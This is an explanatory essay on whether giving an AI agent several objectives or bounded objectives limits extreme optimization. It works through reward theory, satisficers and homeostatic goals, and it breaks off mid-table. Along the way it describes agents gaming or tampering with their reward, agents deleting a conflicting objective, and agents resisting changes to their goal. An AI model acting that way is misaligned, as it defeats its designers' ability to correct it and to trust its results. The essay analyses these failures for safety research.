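# Bounded Objectives or Multiple Objectives: Which One Restrains a Maximizing Agent?

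## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, a rule that scores outcomes as better or worse. AI safety researchers worry about agents that always choose whatever scores highest, because a carelessly written objective may give its highest score to an outcome that is disastrous for people. Researchers often propose two remedies. Designers could give the agent several objectives instead of one, so that no single goal crowds out everything else. Or they could limit how much any objective can add to the score, so that past some point more of the same outcome adds little or nothing. Several published proposals make both changes together, which makes it hard to tell which change is responsible for any improvement in safety.

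The usual illustration of the worry is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. This one turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because a future self with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

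The designers of another machine for the same factory might ask for 100 paperclips in the bin, a workshop temperature near 20 degrees and an electricity bill under a fixed sum, with a maximum score for each goal. This machine looks much less dangerous than Bostrom's, but it has three goals instead of one, and each goal has a limit. Comparing the two machines therefore cannot show whether the number of goals or their limits made the difference. Anyone judging such a design needs to know, because a designer can have either feature without the other. An order for exactly 100 paperclips is a single goal with a limit, while an order for as many paperclips, staples and thumbtacks as possible is three goals with no limits.

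### Rewards, utilities and maximizers

Much of the debate takes place in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward as a scalar, or single number, that the agent receives at every time step and that measures progress towards a goal. The agent's task is to maximize a total of these rewards, such as their sum over a fixed number of steps or a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a board-game program that receives 0 until a game ends and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

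A utility function is more general than a reward. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, whether or not the agent ever receives that number as a signal. The difference matters because a reward passes through sensors and code, and an agent that interferes with these can receive the reward without bringing about the intended outcome.

Agents rarely know for certain what an action will lead to. The expected value of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

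E[u] = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value of its objective. If every paperclip counts for one, an action that yields 1,000 paperclips with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 900. Because the word "maximizer" describes how the agent chooses, an agent with a modest objective can also be one. AlphaZero, for example, can never score more than 1 in a game, but its training still pushes it towards the best expected result.

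A scalar reward gives the agent one number, and a vector reward gives it a list of numbers, one for each objective. The rival factory machine might receive separate scores for paperclips, temperature and electricity. To act on these scores, it must still compare whole lists. A rule that turns several scores into one number or one ranking is called a scalarization, and the simplest is a weighted sum. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that designers in conventional reinforcement learning combine the scores before the agent receives them, whereas with vector reward the agent combines them itself, using a utility function that its designers supply. Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, rejected the idea when the three researchers presented it in 2015: "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem." *Illuminating the Three Dogmas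 of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) partly agrees with Sutton. It grants that having several drives does not by itself make scalar reward inadequate, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

The objective designers write down is nearly always a proxy, a stand-in for what they want. An omitted attribute is anything people value that the proxy leaves out.

### Ways for an objective to have a limit

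A plain count of paperclips is unbounded, because it can always go higher. The alternatives go by several names, which the literature does not keep apart very carefully:

- A bounded objective is one whose value can never exceed some finite ceiling.
- A saturating objective is a bounded objective that keeps rising towards its ceiling by ever smaller steps.
- A capped objective is a bounded objective that goes exactly flat once the agent meets a target.
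- A set-point objective, also known as a homeostatic one, is best at a target value and worse both above and below it, as with body temperature.
- A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected value reaches a threshold.

Unlike the other terms, satisficing describes a way of choosing, so it can go with any objective, even an unbounded count of paperclips. An objective has diminishing returns (mathematicians say it is concave) when each further unit adds less value than the last, whether or not the total has a ceiling. The logarithm of the number of paperclips has diminishing returns but no ceiling, since it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in paperclips.

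Some authors define satisficing so that it requires more than one goal. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which borrows ideas from post-growth economics, recommends that AI developers replace optimizing with satisficing, and describes satisficing as meeting "multiple non-substitutable thresholds simultaneously". An agent with a single threshold is not a satisficer under that definition, so anyone who adopts it cannot use the word to ask whether one threshold would be enough.

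### The four basic designs

Crossing the two features gives four designs.

| | Unbounded | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| **One objective** | Make as many paperclips as possible. | Put 100 paperclips in the bin; further paperclips add nothing. |
| **Several objectives** | Make as many paperclips, staples and thumbtacks as possible, and add up the counts. | Put 100 paperclips in the bin, keep the workshop near 20 degrees, and keep the electricity bill under a fixed sum. |

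Bostrom's machine and its rival differ in both the number of their objectives and whether those objectives are bounded. A fair test of either property compares agents that differ only in that property.

*Reward is enough* contains at least two examples of the design with one bounded objective. One is AlphaZero, whose objective is the result of each game. Another is a squirrel whose behaviour Silver and colleagues interpret as maximizing satiation, or "negative hunger", which is highest when hunger is zero. They do not offer the squirrel as a model of restraint. To keep hunger down, it has to recognize good nuts, plan where to store them, remember where they are and bluff about the locations to other squirrels. An agent whose reward is capped at any one moment can therefore still do a great deal to maximize it.

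The table leaves out other things that could make an agent safer and that often accompany the two features. A design may have diminishing returns without any ceiling. Its extra objective may happen to cover an attribute that the old proxy omitted, in which case the benefit comes from the content of that objective rather than from having two objectives. The designers may have penalized effort, or the agent may search less hard for the best option.

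### The case for several objectives

*Reward is enough* hypothesizes that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent pebble-collecting technology and build a corporation. The researchers present it as good news that such a simple reward can produce so much ability.

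Vamplew, Smith and colleagues return to the problem of the paperclip maximizer in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply they first posted in 2021. They argue that unrestricted maximization of a single reward may well produce complex and intelligent behaviour, but is inherently dangerous. For this reason, they report, safety researchers have favoured either satisficing or measures of utility with several objectives, including safety or ethics, over unbounded maximization. In this passage they present satisficing and multiple objectives as alternatives, but do not say whether either would work alone or whether they work for the same reason.

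For satisficing, Vamplew and colleagues cite a paper by Jessica Taylor on quantilizers, agents that sample from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the single best. This limits the search and requires neither a ceiling on the objective nor a second objective. Taylor's abstract, printed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. The fault there is that the function omits something that matters. One sentence and its supporting reference therefore introduce four candidate causes: the missing ceiling, the single objective, the omitted attribute and the strength of the search.

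The rest of the reply's argument is mostly about specifying and correcting rewards. Vamplew and colleagues imagine agents that trade locally generated electricity for homeowners and are rewarded for keeping households comfortable at low cost. Bluff bids might serve that reward well while being unacceptable to everybody else. Designers will not get such a reward right at the first attempt, and people disagree about what right would be, so Vamplew and colleagues recommend keeping the objectives separate, where people can inspect and adjust the trade-offs. Their other example is a parrot loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh animal safety against production could detect its own uncertainty about the trade-off and hand the decision to a person or shut down. Separate scores have these advantages whether the objectives are bounded or unbounded. The advantages help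 people notice and repair a bad trade-off, but they do not themselves give the agent less reason to go to extremes. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach does not guarantee a manageable superhuman system.

In their shorter essay on the same theme, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley locate the danger in "unbounded maximisation of a simple objective". This describes two problems, that the objective is simple and that its maximisation is unbounded. They propose adding rewards for safety, law, social norms and ethics to the primary reward. This addresses the first problem, but it does not limit the maximisation unless the added objectives or the rule for combining them happen to supply a limit.

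The most direct argument that having multiple objectives in itself restrains an agent comes from Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. They suggest that each objective can act as a safety objective against all the others. An agent told only to maximize human happiness might lock humanity in a comfortable cage; an objective for human autonomy would count against that plan. This is plausible, but it works only if the loss of autonomy outweighs the gain in happiness, which depends on how the scores combine. Smith and colleagues recognize this and propose a concave transformation that shrinks the value of large gains and magnifies losses, so that harm to one objective limits the pursuit of another. The argument for multiple objectives therefore appears to depend on their shape as well. The paper also lists drawbacks of having many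 objectives, including the difficulty of putting them on comparable scales and the exponential growth in the number of ways they can combine, which may make the agent harder to predict.

### The case for bounded objectives, and for having several of them

Roland Pihlakas, one of the three authors of that review, made a fuller case for homeostatic goals in 2025. Living things do not maximize food or warmth. They keep temperature, hunger and social contact within a range, and too much is harmful in the same way as too little, even by the standard of the need in question. Pihlakas proposes to build AI agents along these lines. A simple version gives each objective a target t and penalizes the squared distance of the actual level x from it:

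U = −[(x₁ − t₁)² + (x₂ − t₂)² + …]

The best possible score is zero, reached when every variable is on target. Squaring the misses also penalizes lopsided results. Missing two targets by 2 units each loses 4 + 4 = 8 points, while meeting one exactly and missing the other by 4 loses 16.

Pihlakas holds that such goals are safer because they are bounded. An agent with an order for 100 paperclips makes about that many and then has nothing further to do, provided its other goals are also in their comfortable range. Because the agent can gain only a limited amount from each goal, it has less reason to take extreme measures. This reasoning would apply even to an agent with one goal, but Pihlakas also argues for multiple goals. When many goals must all be satisfied together, a massive effort on one pushes the others off target, which gives the agent a reason to choose a middle course. The first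 argument concerns keeping a single variable near its target and the second concerns sharing attention among several, two kinds of balancing that Pihlakas distinguishes.

A standard objection to giving an agent many objectives is that each one is another proxy for the agent to game. Pihlakas replies that the objection applies only when the objectives are unbounded and the designers add them up linearly. The agent then tends towards a corner solution, an optimum that puts everything into one objective, usually the easiest to increase, and nothing into the others. In this reply Pihlakas concedes a lot to the importance of shape, because it implies that having several objectives does not by itself restrain the agent.

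Pihlakas does not claim that homeostasis is sufficient either. Responding to the objection that a limited agent might build an unlimited successor, Pihlakas called homeostasis one required property among others and repeated that no powerful agent should have a single objective. The full proposal also does not fit into one cell of the table, because it mixes bounded objectives with concave ones, such as accumulating money, which would have diminishing returns but no ceiling.

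### The dangers under the name of extreme optimization

People who say that a design prevents extreme optimization may be referring to any of at least six dangers. A design can remove one of these dangers without affecting another.

- Overproduction: the agent makes far more of something than anybody wants, as Bostrom's machine does.
- Damage to omitted attributes: the agent destroys something its objective does not mention, as when Taylor's trader crashes the market. A cap on the trader's winnings is no help if a crash is the quickest way to reach the cap.
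- Reckless gambles: the agent stakes everything on a small chance of an enormous payoff. Offered 1,000 paperclips for certain or a 1% chance of 1,000,000, an agent that simply counts paperclips takes the gamble, because its expected value is 10,000, and 99 times in 100 it ends up with nothing.
- Endless pursuit of certainty: the agent has done what its objective asks and goes on spending resources to make surer of it. With 100 paperclips already in the bin, it can still raise the probability that they are all there from 99.99% to 99.9999% by recounting them or building walls around them. Pihlakas sees the same risk in safety goals, since an agent with an overly strong safety constraint might devote the universe to verifying that it is safe.
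- Power-seeking: the agent chooses actions that keep more options or resources within its reach, including the option of continuing with its present goal when people would like to change it.
- Gaming of the reward: the agent obtains the signal without the result that the signal was meant to track. It may exploit a loophole in the task, or it may tamper with the reward channel itself, which researchers call wireheading.

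Having multiple objectives can create a form of gaming that isn't available to an agent with only one. Smith and colleagues point out that an agent whose objectives conflict strongly might have an incentive to modify or delete one of them so that it can score higher on the others.

Bounded rewards have their own trouble with gaming, which Metoyer (2026) tested directly in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and gave them an additional reward for relieving three internal needs. That reward was bounded because no agent could collect more relief in an episode than the needs it started with. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs at once. The agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action available, against 71 of 80 without it. The bound still worked in theory, since Metoyer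 calculated that on each of 200 sampled layouts, some way of completing the task earned more than any amount of tampering without completing it. But the learning algorithm did not learn to do so, and the agents' behaviour stayed close to random.

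## Rewrite the several objectives as one

Suppose a designer claims that a factory agent is safe because it has three objectives. One way to test this claim is to look for a single objective that would lead to the same choices. If one exists, an agent with that objective would behave identically to the original and be just as safe. The number of objectives then couldn't explain the agent's safety, which would have to come from something both agents share, such as what their objectives cover or how those objectives are limited.

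This test is too easy to pass if it covers only what the agent does. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts in each state of its environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Almost any behaviour can therefore be described as maximizing something. A convincing rewrite should reproduce the agent's ranking of all its options, including those it would choose only if the better ones were unavailable. Skalse and Abate argue that the whole ranking also matters in practice, because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward has to rank the mediocre policies correctly too.

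### Rules that reduce to a single number

The easiest case is a weighted sum. If a staple is worth twice as much as a paperclip, the agent's score is

u = clips + 2 × staples.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent gets the same expected value whether it combines the two counts at every step or only at the end. Ordinary single-objective algorithms can therefore solve such a problem, as Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024) point out in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

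Taking the minimum also combines several objectives into one. An agent with the objective u = min(clips, staples) scores 3 for an outcome with 3 clips and 5 staples, and it gains nothing from a sixth staple. It balances clips and staples much more evenly than the agent with the weighted sum does, but it too maximizes a single number.

Both are instances of a general result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* to work out which goals a reward can express. The theorem is about lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. It covers any agent whose ranking of lotteries meets four conditions, or axioms:

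- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin flip between an apple and chocolate is better than a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

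Every such agent has a single utility function whose expected value reproduces the entire ranking, no matter how many objectives the designer started with.

This function has to be a weighted sum only if the agent meets a further condition, which is that it must be indifferent between any two lotteries that are equally good by each objective taken separately. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) draws on this result, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. An agent whose utility is the smaller of its clip and staple counts violates the condition. For example, one lottery gives an even chance of 10 clips and no staples or 10 staples and no clips, while another gives an even chance of 10 of each or none of either. Both give a 50% chance of 10 clips and a 50% chance of 10 staples, but the expected minimum is 0 in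 the first lottery and 5 in the second. The agent prefers the second because it cares whether good results arrive together, and it still has only one utility function.

In a sense, min(clips, staples) is still two objectives, because the formula mentions two things. But counting it that way changes the claim about safety into one about what the formula covers and how it combines those things. A designer can change either while still giving the agent a single score.

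### Armstrong's reduction for satisficers

A satisficer accepts anything good enough, so a theorem about maximizing expected utility does not settle its case. The question came up in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post about whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer. A reader doubted that the argument applied to an agent with several things to satisfice, since maximizing one of them could ruin the agent's chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that several targets reduce to one. An agent that requires E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂ can define

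U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and accept any option with E(U₃) > 0. Here U₃ is the agent's margin on whichever target it is closest to missing. Armstrong concluded that "a multi-satisficer is the same as a single-satisficer", though the reader still thought that a longer list of objectives would cover more of what people value.

The reduction is exact if the agent knows what each option will lead to. Under uncertainty it needs a correction. Set both targets at 4 and offer the agent an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10). The expected value of each objective is 5, so the lottery passes both of the original tests. But whichever way the lottery turns out, one objective misses its target by 4, so E(U₃) = −4 and the lottery fails the combined test. To get the same choices, the agent has to take the expected values before the minimum:

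min(E(U₁) − N₁, E(U₂) − N₂) > 0.

This is still one number with one threshold, so Armstrong's conclusion holds. However, the number is no longer the expected value of any utility function.

### Whether to average before or after combining

The correction turns on a distinction that runs through the whole literature on multiple objectives. A return is the total reward from one run of a task. An agent can average its returns over all the possible runs and then apply its utility function to the averages, which gives the utility of expected returns. Or it can apply the function to each run and then average the results, which gives the expected utility of returns. With a weighted sum the two procedures always agree, but with a minimum they can disagree completely:

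| Option | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) | min(5, 5) = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 |

An agent that averages first takes the lottery, even though one objective is certain to get nothing. If the objectives were production and safety, it would be willing to toss a coin to decide which to abandon. People who recommend the minimum because it protects the worst-off objective presumably want the agent to maximize the expected utility of returns.

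*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for choosing between the two. A delivery company that makes many trips cares about its average speed and fuel use, so its agent can average the outcomes before scoring them. A patient choosing a treatment cares about the effects and side effects in their own case, so the agent should score each outcome separately.

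The same choice arises with only one objective. Another reader in Armstrong's thread contrasted min(E[paperclips], 9) with E[min(paperclips, 9)]. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips makes 10 on average, so it earns the full 9 points if the agent caps the average. If the agent caps each outcome instead, the gamble is worth almost nothing, and the agent has little reason to take it.

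Having several objectives does make this easier to get wrong in practice. Many learning algorithms store the average reward on each objective for each action, which can hide information the agent needs. Vamplew and colleagues tested this with three objectives and a utility equal to twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One action gave (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, so its utility was always 14 − 5 = 9. The other always gave (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 16 − 9 = 7. But the better action's average rewards are (7, −3, −3), which give a utility of only 5. In all but one trial, agents with a learning rate of 0.7 or less settled on the worse action.

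The researchers also found that the problem can occur when the environment involves no chance. If two later actions have equal utility but different lists of rewards, an agent that picks between them at random will average the lists and undervalue the path to those actions. A single-reward agent avoids this because two equally good actions must have the same expected reward.

### The claim that homeostatic drives resist rewriting

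In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon argue that drives are hard to scalarize because of their form, not their number. They regard a drive as a minimum condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximize, because physiological variables have lethal limits. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget.

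Bowling and colleagues showed that goals of this kind can violate independence. To see why, suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible while keeping expected damage to no more than 1.

| Plan | Expected clips | Expected damage | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | 10 | 2 | No |
| Coin flip: careful plan or do nothing | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin flip: reckless plan or do nothing | 5 | 1 | Yes |

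The agent ranks the careful plan above the reckless one. But when each plan is mixed with an even chance of doing nothing, it ranks the reckless mixture above the careful one. This violates the independence axiom. Maximizing the expected value of a single utility function can't produce both rankings, so Hamidi and Deacon are right about this goal.

But the argument depends on the limit applying to an average, while lethal limits apply to the actual temperature. A person whose temperature was 27°C half the time and 47°C the other half would have a healthy average of 37°C and would not survive. A penalty based on the actual temperature, such as the squared distance from 37°C, depends only on what happens, so its expected value satisfies independence. Adding a huge penalty for crossing a lethal limit does not change this. The form that resists rewriting as a single objective is therefore a budget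 for expected risk, which homeostasis does not require.

This resistance does not make the agent safer either. In the example, it allows the agent to follow the reckless plan half the time. Hamidi and Deacon observe that the best policy under such a budget may have to be random, such as foraging half the time.

### Strict priorities

Some rules for combining objectives cannot be rewritten as a single utility function. Under a strict priority rule, the agent compares options on its most important objective and looks at the next one only to break an exact tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. Suppose safety has strict priority over production and both can take any value on a continuous scale. No utility function reproduces this ranking. At each level of safety, the function would need a gap between its value with no production and its value with some production.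 These gaps could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. But a continuous scale has more levels of safety than there are fractions, so no such function can exist.

A single function can have the same best options as several ranked objectives without reproducing their whole ranking. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an agent chooses between outcomes worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first number has priority. The function 10x + y ranks these correctly, giving them 10, 1 and 11 points. But if the agent can randomize, the function gets some expected results in the wrong order. For example, (0.51, 0.49) should beat (0.5, 1), but it gets 5.59 points against 6. A larger weight on x would correct this error but leave others where the first numbers are closer together. The best option is still (1, 1) under both rules.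 The researchers prove that, in any finite problem, a complete and transitive ranking with a best option in every state has a single function with the same best options. An agent that always found the best option would behave the same way with that function as its only objective.

If safety comes in whole units, one function can put all definite outcomes in the right order:

u = safety + production / (production + 1).

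The production term approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no amount of production makes up for a lost unit of safety. Any function that reproduces the priority has to limit how much production can add to the score, because safety level 3 with any amount of production must score below level 4. Strict priority is thus partly a way of bounding the lower-ranked objective, but it places no limit on the top-ranked one. If the top-ranked objective is continuous, exact ties will hardly ever occur, so in practice the agent will maximize that objective and ignore the rest.

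### Options the agent does not rank

An agent may also fail to rank some of its options. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would be willing to swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options. Some of these preferences need at least two members, so they can't be redescribed as a single objective.

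A committee whose members can each veto a change is the best argument so far that several objectives can restrain an agent. If one member counts paperclips and the other counts staples, both without bound, a committee with 100 clips and 50 staples would accept a change to 110 clips and 50 staples but refuse a million clips and 49 staples. The vetoes prevent it from sacrificing one objective for another and make it favour the status quo. They do not prevent overproduction, because the committee will go on accepting more clips and more staples forever. They also do not protect an attribute that no member counts.

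Wentworth later doubted that such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is Lorell's favourite and Wentworth's least favourite. Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They therefore sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability, and they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. On average they then get less mushroom and more pepperoni, which suits them both. By repeating the process they arrive at a complete ranking, and the committee becomes a single utility maximizer.

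If this argument is right, an agent that can modify itself or make binding commitments has a reason to remove its own vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as intuitive, not rigorous. It assumes that the members agree about which offers will come along, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. An agent might also avoid getting stuck by using a different rule for choosing among unranked options. The vetoes might therefore restrain an agent, but a designer would have to protect them.

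A designer can also build an agent that leaves some options unranked, without setting up a committee. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that choose at random between some short and long courses of action. It interprets this as a lack of preference between them and notes that no agent of this kind maximizes the expected value of a utility function.

### Rewards that ignore the past

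In standard reinforcement learning, a reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Several results show that far fewer goals can be rewritten as a single Markov reward than as a single utility function. Hamidi and Deacon cite one of these results in favour of keeping objectives separate, but most of the results have little to do with the number of objectives.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent moves between two states and has the same two actions in each. The acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. For both of these policies to be optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each state, which makes taking the same action in both states optimal too.

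Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the problem with two rewards and a minimum for each. Every use of the second action earns +1 on one reward and −1 on the other, and the totals must be at least 2 and at least −8. Miura also proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, some list of rewards with minimums separates it from the unacceptable ones, provided that the two sets do not lead to the same behaviour. The two-state example needs only one objective, even though the general result seems to favour several. One reward is the negative of the other, so together they require the discounted total of a single quantity to lie between 2 and 8. A single set-point objective with a target of 5 and a tolerance of 3 would impose the same requirement.

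Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priority, maximizing the minimum, counting how many thresholds the agent has met, and maximizing one reward subject to a floor on another. The threshold rule fails even with one reward and one threshold. They also prove that, with the discount factors people normally use, no Markov reward can reproduce the logarithm of another reward's return or any other standard risk-averse function of it. So even a single objective with diminishing returns on its total can't be expressed as a Markov reward. The curve in the function causes the failure, whatever the number of objectives.

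The reason is that, with a curved function, the value of the next reward depends on what the agent already has. Memory supplies the missing information. Bowling and colleagues point out that under the four axioms a designer can always define

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step).

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history. For example, if the objective is min(clips, staples), an agent with 3 clips and 5 staples should get 1 point for its next clip and nothing for its next staple. This reward is easy to calculate if the agent's state includes both counts, and impossible otherwise. Vamplew and colleagues add that with discounting, the agent must also keep track of the time.

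Several objectives do create a new difficulty when they discount the future at different rates, as an example from Pitis shows. Playing earns 0.5 a day, and its value halves with each day of delay. Working earns 0.3 a day, and its value falls by only a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever 1.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today. It faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. Pitis shows that no single Markov reward combines such objectives consistently, but that adding one remembered quantity for each objective fixes the problem.

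Memory does not help with a budget for expected damage, options that the agent does not rank, or a strict priority over continuous quantities, because each of these breaks one of the four axioms. It also does not help with a single objective such as "always be able to return to the start", which Skalse and Abate show no ordinary reward can express in every environment. That instruction depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did.

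### Practical reasons to keep the scores separate

Even when a single objective would lead to the same choices, designers may have good reasons to give an agent several scores. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened or that a gain in production cancelled out a loss in safety, and separate scores distinguish the two cases. They can also let a user change the weights later without retraining the agent. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe algorithms that learn policies for many different weights in parallel, often with a single neural network. The user can then compare the results and switch between policies.

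These advantages come from separating the reward from the utility function, which is possible even with one reward. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a mining company that might break its sales contracts for the chance of a big find. The only reward is the quantity mined. The utility function converts this into money and, if the company delivers too little, subtracts the contract penalty and the estimated damage to its reputation. Nobody knows in advance how large that damage would be, so the agent learns a policy for each of several estimates and the managers choose one of the policies.

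Zhou, Chen and He (2026) make a more ambitious case for separate scores in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*. They accept a single score when the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and open to legitimate trade-offs. They think much of the work of advanced AI systems fails these conditions, because a system must first determine which objectives apply and which of them are constraints. For example, the helpfulness of an answer should not excuse a violation of privacy. Much of this concerns how to specify an objective, and a single utility function can include the context in the outcome it scores. The ban on trade-offs is harder to accommodate. If it is absolute, privacy has strict priority, and the system may not accept even a tiny extra probability of a leak in order to be more useful. Almost any answer based on personal data carries some such probability.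 Designers who tolerate a small one are trading some privacy for usefulness, and they can include that trade-off in a single function.

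## Identify how each objective is limited

Once a designer has rewritten several objectives as one function, the agent's choices depend on the shape of that function. Saturating, capped and set-point objectives can all be called "bounded", but they have different shapes and lead to different choices. Some of them restrain the agent much less than a reader might expect from the word.

### The formulas

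Let x be the number of paperclips and N the target. The examples use N = 9, the target in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*.

| Kind of limit | Formula | 9 paperclips | 20 paperclips | 1,000,000 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 9 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Saturating | x / (1 + x) | 0.9 | 0.952 | 0.999999 |
| Capped | min(x, N) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Set-point | −(x − N)² | 0 | −121 | about −1 trillion |
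| Threshold | accept if E[x] ≥ N | accept | accept | accept |

The threshold gives no score at all, since it only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

These kinds of limit are easy to confuse. Two people commenting on Armstrong's post argued at length about bounded utility before one noticed that they had different functions in mind. With x / (|x| + 1), the agent always wants more paperclips, whereas with a function that stops at 9 it doesn't. They settled on calling the first a bounded maximiser and the second a maximiser with a cutoff.

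### When the agent knows what will happen

Suppose the agent knows exactly how many paperclips, x, each option will produce. If f is strictly increasing, meaning that a larger x always gives a larger f(x), then the agent ranks the options in the same order whether it scores them by x or by f(x). The option with the most paperclips comes first in both cases.

The saturating objective is strictly increasing, because one more paperclip always adds 1 / ((x + 1)(x + 2)) to the score. After a million paperclips this is about a trillionth of a point, but an agent that picks the highest score will still take it if nothing else is at stake. An agent with this objective alone would turn as much of the Earth into paperclips as Bostrom's machine would. The same is true of the logarithm, the square root and every other curve that never stops rising. (Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds x / (1 + x) to exactly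 1 once x passes about 10¹⁶, so a real program would eventually stop distinguishing larger totals, though not at a point that any designer chose.)

A gain of a trillionth of a point may be too small to justify an action that incurs a penalty or harms another objective. The curve then helps restrain the agent, but only because the function also includes that penalty or other objective.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) relies on the same fact for a different purpose. It proposes training AI systems so that money and computing power have diminishing value for them. Forethought argues that diminishing value affects only which gambles a system prefers and doesn't by itself make the system work less hard as it gets richer. If the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001, the system prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001.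 People slow down as they get rich because they also care about effort, and Forethought hopes to train AI systems that don't care about it. Forethought therefore sees continued effort as an advantage of diminishing returns, while a designer who wanted the agent to stop would see it as a failure.

A flat region or a downturn in an objective changes how an agent chooses between known outcomes. The capped agent is indifferent between 9 paperclips and a million, while the set-point agent prefers exactly 9. But a cap or set point matters only if the agent can reach it. If a factory can make at most ten million paperclips, a cap of 10³⁰ has no effect on what the agent does there.

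### When the agent has to gamble

Under uncertainty, applying a nonlinear function to an agent's scores can change its choices, even if the function is strictly increasing. Only increasing linear functions, such as doubling every score or adding 1 to it, are sure to leave the choices unchanged. For example, Forethought recommends the function 1 − e^(−0.01x), where x is the AI system's wealth in dollars, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training language models towards −e^(−0.01x). The first function has a ceiling of 1 and the second a ceiling of 0, but an agent maximizing either would make the same choice in every gamble. The height of the ceiling therefore doesn't by itself affect the choices of an agent with a single objective.

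Whether an objective has a ceiling does matter. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none.

| Objective | Sure 20 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | astronomical | gamble |
| log(1 + x) | 3.04 | still enormous | gamble |
| x / (1 + x) | 0.952 | just under 0.9 | sure 20 |
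| min(x, 9) | 9 | 8.1 | sure 20 |
| −(x − 9)² | −121 | enormously negative | sure 20 |
| accept if E[x] ≥ 9 | accept | accept | either |

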